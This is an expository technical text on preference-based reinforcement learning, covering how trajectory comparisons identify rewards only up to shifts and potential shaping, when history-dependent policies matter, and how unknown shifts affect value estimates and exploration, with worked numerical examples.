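# Reward shifts and history-dependent policies in preference-based reinforcement learning

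## Learning from comparisons of trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces these rewards with human comparisons. A person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner works out how to act from many such choices. The approach is attractive when nobody can write down a good reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, and dates the idea to two independent papers of 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later and became familiar through the training of language models. It now also covers other kinds of feedback,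 such as numerical ratings and corrections.

Comparisons give the learner less information than rewards do, so it is not obvious which standard algorithms still work with them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, argued that most of the algorithms they considered, which estimate the future reward from each state, cannot be applied directly to comparisons. They gave two reasons, one about rewards and one about memory.

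### Episodes, policies and values

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon $H$ (the number of steps in an episode) and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One episode produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$, and an unbroken piece of a trajectory is a segment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step also gives a reward $r_h(s,a)$, and the learner tries to maximize the expected total. This total is called an additive reward because it is a sum of numbers that each depend on one step's state and action.

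A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number. The step number matters because the episode ends, so an action that brings a reward three steps later is worth taking early but pointless at the last step. A history-dependent policy can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Usage varies a little; Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, follow Puterman's textbook and reserve "stationary" for a policy that applies the same rule at every step.

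The class of history-dependent policies is far larger than the class of Markov policies. With ten states, four actions and five steps, a deterministic Markov policy is a table with 50 entries, one for each state and step. A deterministic history-dependent policy needs an entry for every history that could precede a choice, about 26 million in total.

The value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of rewards from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$. The action value $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed to be $a$. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set all values after step $H$ to zero, since nothing remains to collect. The best achievable values, marked with a star, then satisfy the Bellman equation:

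$$V_h^{*}(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{*}(s')\Big],\qquad V_{H+1}^{*}(s)=0.$$

The bracketed term is $Q_h^{*}(s,a)$. Computing the left side from the right is called a Bellman backup, and doing these backups in order from the last step to the first solves the problem.

Here is a small case. A delivery robot has two steps and starts at a depot. It can take the road, which pays 1 at once and leads to the town for certain, or the track, which pays nothing and leads to the town or the harbour with probability one half each. At the second step the best delivery in the town pays 2 and the best one at the harbour pays 5. So $V_2^{*}(\text{town})=2$ and $V_2^{*}(\text{harbour})=5$. One step back,

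$$Q_1^{*}(\text{depot},\text{road})=1+2=3,\qquad Q_1^{*}(\text{depot},\text{track})=0+\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 5=3.5.$$

The robot should take the track, although it pays less at once, and the depot is worth 3.5.

When the rewards and transitions are known, computing the values by backups is routine. A value-based method estimates the values from data, using approximate backups, and acts on the estimates. When there are too many states to list the values in a table, the learner picks its estimate from a family of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. This is called function approximation.

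### Why ordinary reinforcement learning can forget the past

The backup for the robot used one number for the town and one for the harbour, regardless of what had happened on the way there. To see why this is valid, suppose the robot reaches its last step with some amount already collected. Its final total is that amount plus the last reward. The amount already collected is the same whichever action it now takes, so the best last action depends only on the state. $V_H^{*}$ is therefore a function of the state alone, the bracket one step earlier depends only on the current state and action, and the same argument applies at each earlier step back to step 1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the formal version, along with Bellman's own statement of the principle, that whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must be optimal for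 the state they led to.

The argument leans on two facts. Transitions ignore the past, and rewards add up.

A second argument for the same conclusion makes it clearer where that conclusion could fail. A policy's expected total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, because the total is the sum of the rewards from those visits. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, under mild conditions, for every history-dependent policy there is a Markov policy with the same expected visits, and so the same expected reward. In each state, this Markov policy takes each action in the same proportion as the original policy does over all its visits to that state.

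Their illustration has a single state with two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. Consider a policy that loops twice and then stops. Laroche and colleagues count it as non-Markov because they do not let a Markov policy see the step number. The policy loops on two of its three visits to the state and stops on the other, so the replacement loops with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3 on every visit. On average, the replacement also loops twice and stops once, so both policies have the same expected sum of step rewards. Their trajectories look quite different, though. The original always takes three actions, while the replacement stops at the first action a third of the time and sometimes goes on much longer. Somebody who watches whole episodes could easily tell the two policies apart.

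So a policy can safely ignore history when the objective is the expected sum of step rewards, but this may not hold for other objectives, even when the rewards are observed. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies an objective that favours a high total reward but penalises variation in it. The optimal policy may then need to keep track of the rewards collected so far, so a search restricted to Markov policies can miss it.

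### One bit for two episodes

In each round of the protocol that Chen and colleagues study, the learner picks two policies and runs each for one episode. A person compares the two trajectories, and the learner receives a single bit, which is 1 if the person preferred the first and 0 if they preferred the second. The learner sees every state and action in both trajectories but no rewards. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model assigns each pair a probability that the person prefers the first trajectory and treats the bit as a random draw with that probability.

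Most work in the field derives that probability from a hidden number. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, attach to each trajectory a score that the learner can neither see nor ask for. Call it the trajectory utility, $u(\tau)$. The probability that the person prefers the first trajectory is then

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\sigma\big(u(\tau_1)-u(\tau_2)\big),$$

where the link function $\sigma$ is an increasing function that turns a difference in utility into a probability. The commonest choice is the logistic function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and with it the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after a paper of 1952.

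Suppose one trajectory has utility 4 and the other 3. The difference is 1, so the person prefers the first trajectory with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The probability would be 0.5 if the utilities were equal and about 0.88 if the difference were 2. We can also estimate the difference from the person's choices. If they pick the first trajectory in 73% of a great many trials, the difference is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The choices don't determine the utilities themselves, since utilities of 104 and 103 would produce the same 73%.

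The utility in the formula does not have to be an additive reward. Pacchiano and colleagues let it depend on features of the whole trajectory, with additive utility as a special case.

Chen and colleagues assume even less. Their preference function can assign any probability to a pair, provided that the chance of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ and the chance of preferring $\tau_2$ to $\tau_1$ sum to one. The link-function model is a special case. This generality matters when preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of utilities can reproduce them. Cyclic preferences can arise even when the judge follows a clear rule. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a judge who rates a robot on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option wins on two of the three.

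Without utilities, "the best policy" needs another definition. Chen and colleagues use the win probability, the chance that a trajectory from one policy is preferred to a trajectory from another. They assume there is a von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats with probability above one half. Regret is then the total amount, over the course of learning, by which this policy's win probability against the learner's choices exceeds one half. Pacchiano and colleagues aim instead for the highest expected utility. The two goals can favor different policies, because a policy with rare large successes and frequent small failures may have a high expected utility and still lose most of its comparisons.

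### Step rewards, episode scores and comparisons

The following example contrasts comparisons with the two richer kinds of feedback. Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip by road to the town, with rewards 1 and 2, and one trip by track to the harbour, with rewards 0 and 5. Suppose also that a person's utility for a trip equals its total reward.

| Feedback | What the learner receives from the two trips |
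|---|---|
| A reward for every step | 1 and 2 for the first trip, 0 and 5 for the second |
| One score for each episode | 3 for the first trip, 5 for the second |
| One comparison of the two episodes | A single bit, which favours the second trip with probability 0.88 |

Step rewards can be used directly in the Bellman equation. They also show how much reward each action earned, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* identifies this extra information as what makes credit assignment possible. An episode score combines all the steps into one number. If the reward is additive, a learner can still recover the step rewards from the scores of many overlapping trajectories, much as one can work out the price of each item from enough supermarket totals. If the score is a judgment of the episode as a whole, it may not break down into step rewards.

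Comparing two episodes also removes information about the absolute level of their scores. Chen and colleagues make this precise with a construction that scores each episode as a success or failure, prefers the success, and breaks ties with a coin toss. If the episodes succeed with probabilities $g_1$ and $g_2$, the first wins with probability $(g_1-g_2+1)/2$. Success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 therefore give 0.65, as do success rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Episode scores can be turned into comparisons this way, but the 0.65 alone is not enough to tell which pair of success rates produced it. This is also why Pacchiano and colleagues could not directly reuse earlier algorithms for episode scores, which rely on absolute feedback.

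### The claim of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues observe that most algorithms for standard reinforcement learning with general function approximation estimate values by Bellman backups. They give two reasons why such algorithms cannot be applied directly to comparisons of trajectories.

1. The learner cannot estimate the value of a policy, because the rewards are hidden and comparisons identify them only up to shifts. A shift is a change to the reward that adds the same amount to the utility of every trajectory compared, as in the step from utilities of 4 and 3 to utilities of 104 and 103.
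2. The best policy may be history-dependent, because the person judges whole trajectories and the judgement need not break up into steps. Standard algorithms search among Markov policies only.

Pacchiano and colleagues had made the second point a year earlier, and Colaço Carr and colleagues still list the setting of Chen and colleagues among those where stationary policies are not guaranteed to do as well as history-dependent ones.

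Chen and colleagues give a slightly different explanation when they present their own algorithm, which keeps a set of promising policies instead of a table of values. They write that Bellman updates fail because the environment can be non-Markovian. That wording is loose. In their own definitions, the person's judgement may depend on history, but the next state depends only on the current state and action, as in any Markov decision process.

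The two reasons are also independent. Shifts are present even when the utility is perfectly additive and a Markov policy is optimal. If a person's utility depends on how the robot reached the harbour, the best policy may need memory even for a learner who could observe every utility exactly. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, so each part of the claim needs its own test.

They are worth testing because common practice seems to ignore both. In the recipe that Kaufmann and colleagues describe as generic, the learner writes the utility as a sum of step rewards, fits those rewards to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, and passes the result to a standard algorithm, which may well be value-based. Chen and colleagues said only that the standard algorithms cannot be applied *directly*, and the recipe first selects one reward function out of the many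 that explain the comparisons equally well and assumes that the person's judgement is additive. The selection may turn out to be harmless, but the assumption can be false.

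## Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

A shift adds the same constant $c$ to the utility of every trajectory compared. The link function takes only the difference between two utilities, so $c$ cancels:

$$\sigma\big((u(\tau_1)+c)-(u(\tau_2)+c)\big)=\sigma\big(u(\tau_1)-u(\tau_2)\big).$$

No number of comparisons can reveal $c$. But $c$ is also all that they leave open about the utilities, provided that the link function is known and strictly increasing. Suppose $u$ and $u'$ produce the same probability for every pair of trajectories. A strictly increasing link never gives two different differences the same probability, so $u$ and $u'$ agree on every difference. Now choose any trajectory $\tau_0$ as the reference trajectory, the fixed point from which to measure the others. Agreement on differences means that $u'(\tau)-u'(\tau_0)=u(\tau)-u(\tau_0)$ for every $\tau$, which rearranges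 to

$$u'(\tau)=u(\tau)+c,\qquad c=u'(\tau_0)-u(\tau_0).$$

The same cancellation limits what a good fit to the comparisons can guarantee. Let $e(\tau)$ be the error of a fitted utility on trajectory $\tau$. This error affects the predicted outcome of a comparison only through the difference $e(\tau_1)-e(\tau_2)$. If the two trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, the average square of this difference is twice the variance of $e$. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) rewrites the error on pairs as a variance in this way when it proves what Bradley-Terry comparisons identify. A fit that is 100 too high on every trajectory has an error with zero variance, so it predicts comparisons as well as the true utility does.

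All this assumes that utility is a single number. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, also let the judge answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. Each trajectory then has one utility per objective, and the added constant is no longer the only ambiguity. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the sum and spread of the utility differences between the two trajectories. Subtracting each objective's utility from twice the average utility across objectives changes neither. With three objectives, this turns differences of (3, 0, 0), where the first trajectory is no worse on any objective, into (−1, 2, 2), where it is worse on the first, yet the model assigns the same probabilities in both cases. An unknown constant is a milder ambiguity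 because it never changes which trajectory is better.

### Moving reward between steps

If the utility is an additive reward, a learner usually wants the step rewards as well as their totals. Comparisons leave much more open about these. Give each state at each step a number $\Phi_h(s)$, its potential, and set the potential after the last step to zero. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds the next state's potential to each step's reward and subtracts the present state's:

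$$r'_h=r_h+\Phi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\Phi_h(s_h).$$

Over a whole trajectory, every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the trajectory enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, and only the potential of the starting state remains:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r'_h=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h-\Phi_1(s_1).$$

If all starting states have the same potential, shaping changes every return (the total reward of a trajectory) by the same amount. The shaping is then a shift, which cannot be detected by comparing full trajectories.

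The smallest useful example has two steps. At the start, action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to state $u$, where the next reward is 3. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state $v$, where the next reward is 1. Let the potentials be 0 at the start, 2 at $u$ and −1 at $v$.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0 | $0+2-0=2$ |
| State $u$ | 3 | $3+0-2=1$ |
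| Action $b$ | 1 | $1+(-1)-0=0$ |
| State $v$ | 1 | $1+0-(-1)=2$ |

The trajectory through $u$ has a return of 3 and the one through $v$ has a return of 2, both before and after shaping. A person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model therefore picks the first trajectory with probability 0.73 under either set of rewards. But the step rewards are quite different. Action $b$ has the higher immediate reward in the original and the lower one in the shaped version, and the better final state changes from $u$ to $v$. Changing the start potential from 0 to −4 would raise both returns by 4, to 7 and 6, and leave the probability at 0.73.

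The comparisons fix only one number, the difference of 1 between the two returns. This leaves the four step rewards with three degrees of freedom, and the three potentials account for all of them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that this holds in general. Suppose two reward functions give returns that differ by the same constant on every trajectory the environment can produce. Any two continuations from a reachable state $s$ can follow the same opening. The opening contributes equally to both trajectories, so the difference between the two reward functions over the rest of the trajectory must be the same for both continuations. This difference depends only on $s$, and it is the potential of $s$. In the example, the reward remaining at $u$ is 3 in the original and 1 in the shaped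 version, which recovers the potential of 3 − 1 = 2. At $v$ the remaining rewards are 1 and 2, which recovers 1 − 2 = −1.

If a step's reward may depend only on the state and action, there is less freedom to change it, because shaping must fit into a function that does not take the next state as input. Shaping still fits when each action leads to a known next state, as in the example, because the action identifies the next state. But the delivery robot's track leads to the town or the harbour with equal probability, so a single reward for taking the track can include the next state's potential only if the town and the harbour have the same potential. The only remaining freedom is to add a constant to the total reward and choose how to divide it between the first step and the second.

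### What unlimited comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues ask, for many kinds of data, which changes to the reward a learner could not detect even with unlimited data. Their environments run forever, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and a reward may depend on the next state. They consider both noisy comparisons, which follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known parameter $\beta$ for how sharply choices respond to returns, and noiseless comparisons, which always favour the trajectory with the higher return.

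| Data | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with potential zero at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with one common potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping with one common potential at every start, and multiplication by a positive number |
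| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | Multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments more |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories | Shaping with one common potential at every start, and multiplication by a positive number |

In every row, the rewards of steps that never occur in the trajectories or segments are free too. This does no harm while the environment stays the same. But if the learner uses the fitted reward in another environment where those steps can occur, the comparisons do not constrain their rewards.

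The table's first two rows differ by only one constant, so noisy comparisons of full trajectories are nearly as informative as exact scores. Exact scores are less informative than they seem, because even combining the scores of enough overlapping episodes recovers the step rewards only up to shaping with zero potential at the start.

Comparing segments reveals more because a segment can end in the middle of an episode. The potential of its last state then does not cancel, so shaping changes the segment's return by an amount that depends on where it ends. In the example, suppose a person compares only the final step at $u$ with the final step at $v$. The person picks $u$ with probability 0.88 under the original rewards (3 against 1) and 0.27 under the shaped rewards (1 against 2). A few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell which set of rewards is right.

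To show that nothing at all remains free, Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. If $p$ is the probability of preferring the step, its reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The result does not really need an empty segment, which nobody could watch, because comparing a segment with a longer one that begins the same way isolates the reward of the extra steps. The lengths must differ, since comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. In the example, single-step comparisons would fit rewards of 10, 13, 11 and 11 as well as the true 0, 3, 1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly which changes to the reward remain undetectable when segments have a minimum and a maximum length.

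The theorem assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of the rewards inside it, which may not be true. Someone who sees a robot stop one step short of its goal may well give it credit for reaching the goal, and the theorem does not apply to such a judgement.

Noisy judges give more information than perfectly consistent ones because how often they make mistakes depends on how close the returns are. A judge who always picks the higher return shows only which one is higher, so returns of 3 and 2 lead to the same choice as returns of 300 and 2.

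How much comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. One of Skalse and colleagues' examples has a single state and two actions with rewards 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the second action once gives the same return as taking the first action twice. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only their scale remains unknown. If each action ended the episode, there would be no such tie, and rewards of 1 and 3 would produce the same order as rewards of 1 and 100.

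For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give only a lower bound on the ambiguity of the reward, and they note that the ambiguity is greater in some environments. Comparisons of lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, reduce this ambiguity. The judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected return, so whether the judge would give up a guaranteed outcome for a gamble shows how far apart the outcomes' returns are. Noise in the comparisons is then no longer needed to reveal these differences.

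### Starting states that nobody compares

The potential must be the same at every start only if people compare trajectories from different starts. Suppose the robot begins some days at the depot, where its two possible trips have utilities 3 and 5, and other days at a warehouse, where its two possible trips have utilities 8 and 7. If a person only compares trips that began in the same place, adding 100 to the utilities of both warehouse trips doesn't affect the comparisons. They determine the difference in utility between the two trips at each start, which is 2 at the depot and 1 at the warehouse, but leave a separate additive constant undetermined for each start.

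In general, comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each connected piece of a graph that has a point for each trajectory and a line between any two that people have compared. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies comparisons by several experts of unknown reliability, assumes that this graph is connected. Its proof follows a path of comparisons from a reference trajectory to each of the others. With a known link function, adding up the utility differences along the path gives each trajectory's utility relative to the reference. No path joins separate pieces, so the comparisons don't determine the utilities in one piece relative to those in another. If people compare only trajectories with the same start, there is at least one piece per start. Similarly, if they compare only answers to the same prompt, there is at least one piece per prompt.

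Comparing one pair of trips from two different pieces is enough to join the pieces, if people judge that pair often enough to estimate the preference probability. Comparing the warehouse trip worth 7 with the depot trip worth 5 would give a difference of 2, from which every other difference between the two pieces could be calculated.

The learner does not need this extra comparison to rank policies, because a policy does not choose where it starts. If the robot starts at each place half the time, adding 100 to the utility of every trip that starts at the warehouse raises every policy's expected utility by 50, and their ranking stays the same. The learner does need the comparison if it uses the rewards to compare the value of different starts, because the constants change those values.

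Learning from demonstrations leaves a similar ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when an expert chooses better actions more often, but not always, their behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential that may differ from state to state. The expert's actions show which choice is better at the depot and which is better at the warehouse, but not which place is better to start from. Comparisons within a single starting place do not show this either.

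### When the link function is unknown or flat

These results are precise because we know how differences in utility turn into choices. Skalse and colleagues say that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. In the main analysis of *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) assume that the link function is known, equals one half at zero, and has a slope of at least some $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of possible differences. They justify these assumptions with two counterexamples that show what can happen without them.

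The first counterexample, the paper's Lemma 2, applies when the link is unknown. An episode ends in one of three states, and people prefer $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.903. With a logistic link, rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 explain all three probabilities. Rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 also explain them if the link is a bent line that rises from 0.5 with slope 1 up to a reward difference of 0.3, and with slope 0.516 after that. The three probabilities are then $0.5+0.2=0.7$, $0.5+0.3=0.8$ and $0.8+0.516\times0.2=0.903$.

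Now let action $b$ lead to $s_2$ for certain, while action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39. Action $b$ is worth 0 under both explanations. Action $a$ is worth

$$0.61\times0.847-0.39\times1.386\approx-0.024$$

with the logistic link, and

$$0.61\times0.2-0.39\times0.3=+0.005$$

with the bent one. The best action is $b$ in one case and $a$ in the other, and more comparisons of the same three outcomes would not help. Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities for action $a$ the other way round, but then $b$ is best under both explanations. The lemma needs them exchanged, as here.

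The two explanations disagree because the value of the gamble depends on the relative size of two reward gaps, from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and from $s_2$ to $s_3$, and the two links give different relative sizes. Under the logistic link, action $a$ is better when its chance of reaching $s_1$ is above about 0.621. Under the bent link, the threshold is 0.600. The best action differs only between these thresholds, where the wrong action is only slightly worse than the right one. The example proves that comparisons can fail to determine the best policy, but it is little guide to how much worse a policy usually is when the link is mistaken.

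Not knowing the sharpness of a logistic link is harmless, because doubling every utility and halving the sharpness changes neither the choice probabilities nor the ranking of gambles, since all the gaps in utility grow in proportion. With several experts, as in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, choices depend on each expert's reliability multiplied by the difference in return, so reliabilities and returns can be rescaled in the same way. If reliability can be negative, as for an expert who tends to prefer the worse trajectory, reversing the sign of every reliability and every return also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but it swaps the best and worst policies. The learner then needs some reason to believe that at least one particular expert has positive reliability.

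*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with noise that varies between responses. Its model learns a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response of a language model. Comparisons cannot be used to detect a constant added to all the means, or a positive factor multiplying all the means and standard deviations. The paper therefore adds judgements of whether each response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose a response's utility is normally distributed, and exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 and 2 with probability 0.5. The second probability puts the mean at 2, and the first puts 0 one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. Two such probabilities for every response determine both the constant and the factor.

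Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues drops the other assumption. The link is now known, but it is flat except for a jump at zero, so people always choose the better outcome. They prefer $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, and therefore $s_1$ to $s_3$. Action $b$ again leads to $s_2$, while action $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with probability one half each. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three states fit the choices perfectly and make action $a$ worth −0.25, so $b$ is best. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well but make action $a$ worth +0.25, so $a$ is best. This is the noiseless case of Skalse and colleagues, in an example where the ambiguity changes which action is best. A person could resolve it by comparing the gamble itself with the certain outcome, but the protocol shows only single trajectories.

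Both counterexamples require randomness. If every action had a deterministic result and every episode began in the same state, choosing a policy would amount to choosing a trajectory, and the learner would need only the order of the trajectories. The noiseless link reveals that order, as does any strictly increasing link that equals one half at zero, even if its shape is unknown.

A link can also be so nearly flat that telling two rewards apart is possible but takes a very large number of comparisons. The logistic function has slope 0.25 at zero and about 0.000045 at a difference of 10. A trajectory that is better by 10 loses about 4.5 comparisons in 100,000, and one that is better by 11 loses about 1.7. In Wang and colleagues' setting, where step rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can differ by as much as the number of steps $H$. The minimum slope $\alpha$ of the logistic link therefore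 shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer, and the number of comparisons in their guarantee grows with $1/\alpha^2$. They suspect this dependence is too pessimistic, and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the minimum over the whole range.

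## What an unknown shift does to value estimates

Even if the learner knows the link function and has fitted an additive reward that correctly predicts every comparison of full trajectories, that reward can still differ from the person's by potential shaping. A value-based method runs its backups on the fitted reward, so its values may be far from those the person's reward would give. With a fixed horizon, this doesn't change which policy is best. It causes problems when a method depends on the absolute size of a value, when episodes can differ in length, or when the reward is later used in a different environment.

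### Values under potential shaping

Let $V_h$ and $Q_h$ be the best achievable values under the original reward, and let a prime mark the same quantities under the shaped reward. Shaping lowers every value by the potential of the state:

$$V'_h(s)=V_h(s)-\Phi_h(s),\qquad Q'_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-\Phi_h(s).$$

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step all values and potentials are zero, so the claim holds there. If it holds at step $h+1$, the backup at step $h$ gives

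$$Q'_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_h+\Phi_{h+1}(s')-\Phi_h(s)+V_{h+1}(s')-\Phi_{h+1}(s')\,\big]=Q_h(s,a)-\Phi_h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Its potential enters with a plus sign through the reward and with a minus sign through the next value, so it cancels wherever the action leads. Taking the maximum over actions gives the claim for $V'_h$. The same steps work for the values of any fixed policy, with an average over its actions in place of the maximum.

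Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value, stays the same. Shaping also leaves the advantage of each action, $A_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$, unchanged. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the others.

In the earlier two-step example, action $a$ leads to $u$ and action $b$ leads to $v$. The potentials are 0 at the start, 2 at $u$ and −1 at $v$.

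| Quantity | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $u$ | 3 | 1 |
| Value of $v$ | 1 | 2 |
| Value of action $a$ at the start | $0+3=3$ | $2+1=3$ |
| Value of action $b$ at the start | $1+1=2$ | $0+2=2$ |
| Advantage of $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of $b$ | −1 | −1 |

The shift reverses the order of the values of $u$ and $v$, so anyone who ranked the two states by value would get them backwards. But the learner at the start chooses an action by adding the reward for reaching each state to that state's value. The shift lowers the value of $u$ by 2 and raises the reward for action $a$ by 2, so $a$ is still best by the same margin of 1.

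Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is a special case. In an episode of fixed length $H$, it raises every value at step $h$ by $c(H-h+1)$, the constant times the number of steps left, whatever the state.

Hidden rewards therefore leave the value of a policy undetermined, as Chen and colleagues correctly say. But to choose between two policies, the learner needs only the difference between their values at the starting state, and that state's potential cancels from the difference. If the utility is additive and all episodes have the same length, a value-based method can use any reward that explains the comparisons and still find the best policy.

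### Exploration methods that use absolute values

A learner that does not know its environment has to try actions whose value is uncertain. A common method is to start with estimates that are too high, so that the learner favors untried actions until experience corrects their estimates. Suppose the designer of the two-step example knows that the person's returns lie between 0 and 5. The learner starts both estimates at 5, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and replaces that estimate with the return it observes. If it tries $b$ first, the estimate for $b$ drops to 2. It then tries $a$, observes 3 and keeps choosing $a$.

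Now let the fitted reward have a start potential of −4, which raises both returns by 4. When the learner first tries $b$, it gets 6. This is more than its current estimate of 5 for $a$, so it repeats $b$ forever and never tries $a$, which would give 7.

Truncation can fail in a similar way. Many exploration algorithms add a bonus to uncertain estimates and then cap the result at the largest possible return, because the bonuses would otherwise accumulate across steps. With a cap of 5, returns of 7 and 6 both become 5, and the difference between the actions disappears. In both cases, the designer has applied a range that holds for the person's rewards to a fitted reward with a different range.

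Value-targeted regression, a way of learning the transition probabilities, also needs numbers that comparisons do not supply. It picks a function $V$ of the state, called the target, and looks for the probabilities whose predicted average of $V$ comes closest to what the learner then observes. It does so by minimising

$$\sum\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-V(s'_{\text{observed}})\Big)^2$$

over all the recorded steps. In standard reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues explain, Ayoub and co-workers (2020) use the current optimistic value estimate as the target, which concentrates the effort on differences between next states that affect the return.

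Adding a constant to $V$ does no harm here, because the probabilities sum to one and the constant cancels inside the bracket. A potential that varies between states can do harm. Suppose the delivery robot's track leads to either the town, worth 2, or the harbour, worth 5, and the learner does not know how likely each is. If the harbour has a potential of 3 and the town a potential of 0, both shaped values are 2, so every probability fits the data perfectly. The reward for arriving at the harbour now includes the missing 3. The learner still needs the probability to work out what the track is worth, but can no longer get it from this regression.

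Because their preference function need not come from any utility, Chen and colleagues have no value estimate to use as a target. For each state and action, they instead use the function with values between 0 and 1 on which the remaining candidate models disagree most. If those models put the chance of reaching the town between 0.4 and 0.6, a function equal to 1 in the town and 0 at the harbour gives a disagreement of 0.2, while a constant function gives none. This target depends only on uncertainty about the transitions, so it needs no rewards. However, the regression has to resolve differences between next states that may not matter to the person.

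### Episodes of different lengths

The argument for fixed horizons fails when the learner's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a robot can reach its goal in 3 steps or 10. The returns are −3 and −10, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes the returns to +3 and +10, so the long route becomes better. Any constant above 1 reverses the order, and a constant of exactly 1 gives every route a return of zero. If the robot can drive in circles, a positive reward per step makes it best never to reach the goal.

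People often compare segments of equal length, and these comparisons cannot reveal a constant of this kind because it adds the same amount to each segment. But it adds different amounts to the routes that the learner chooses between, 6 to one and 20 to the other, so comparing the two complete routes would reveal it. With the logistic link, people would choose the short route with probability 0.999 under the original reward and 0.001 under the changed one.

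The usual assumption is that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains that, under this assumption, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policies if all trajectories from any given state have the same length, but may change them if the lengths can differ. Lengths can usually differ in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails.

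Another construction has a similar effect, but only if judges are noiseless. An agent can end the episode with one bad step, which has a reward of −10, or with two milder ones. If each mild step has a reward of −4, the two total −8 and are the better choice, but if each has a reward of −6, they total −12 and the bad step is better. A perfectly consistent judge who compares single steps prefers a mild step to the bad one in both cases. A noisy judge's error rate would distinguish the two cases, but noise does not help with the added constant, which leaves all the gaps between steps unchanged.

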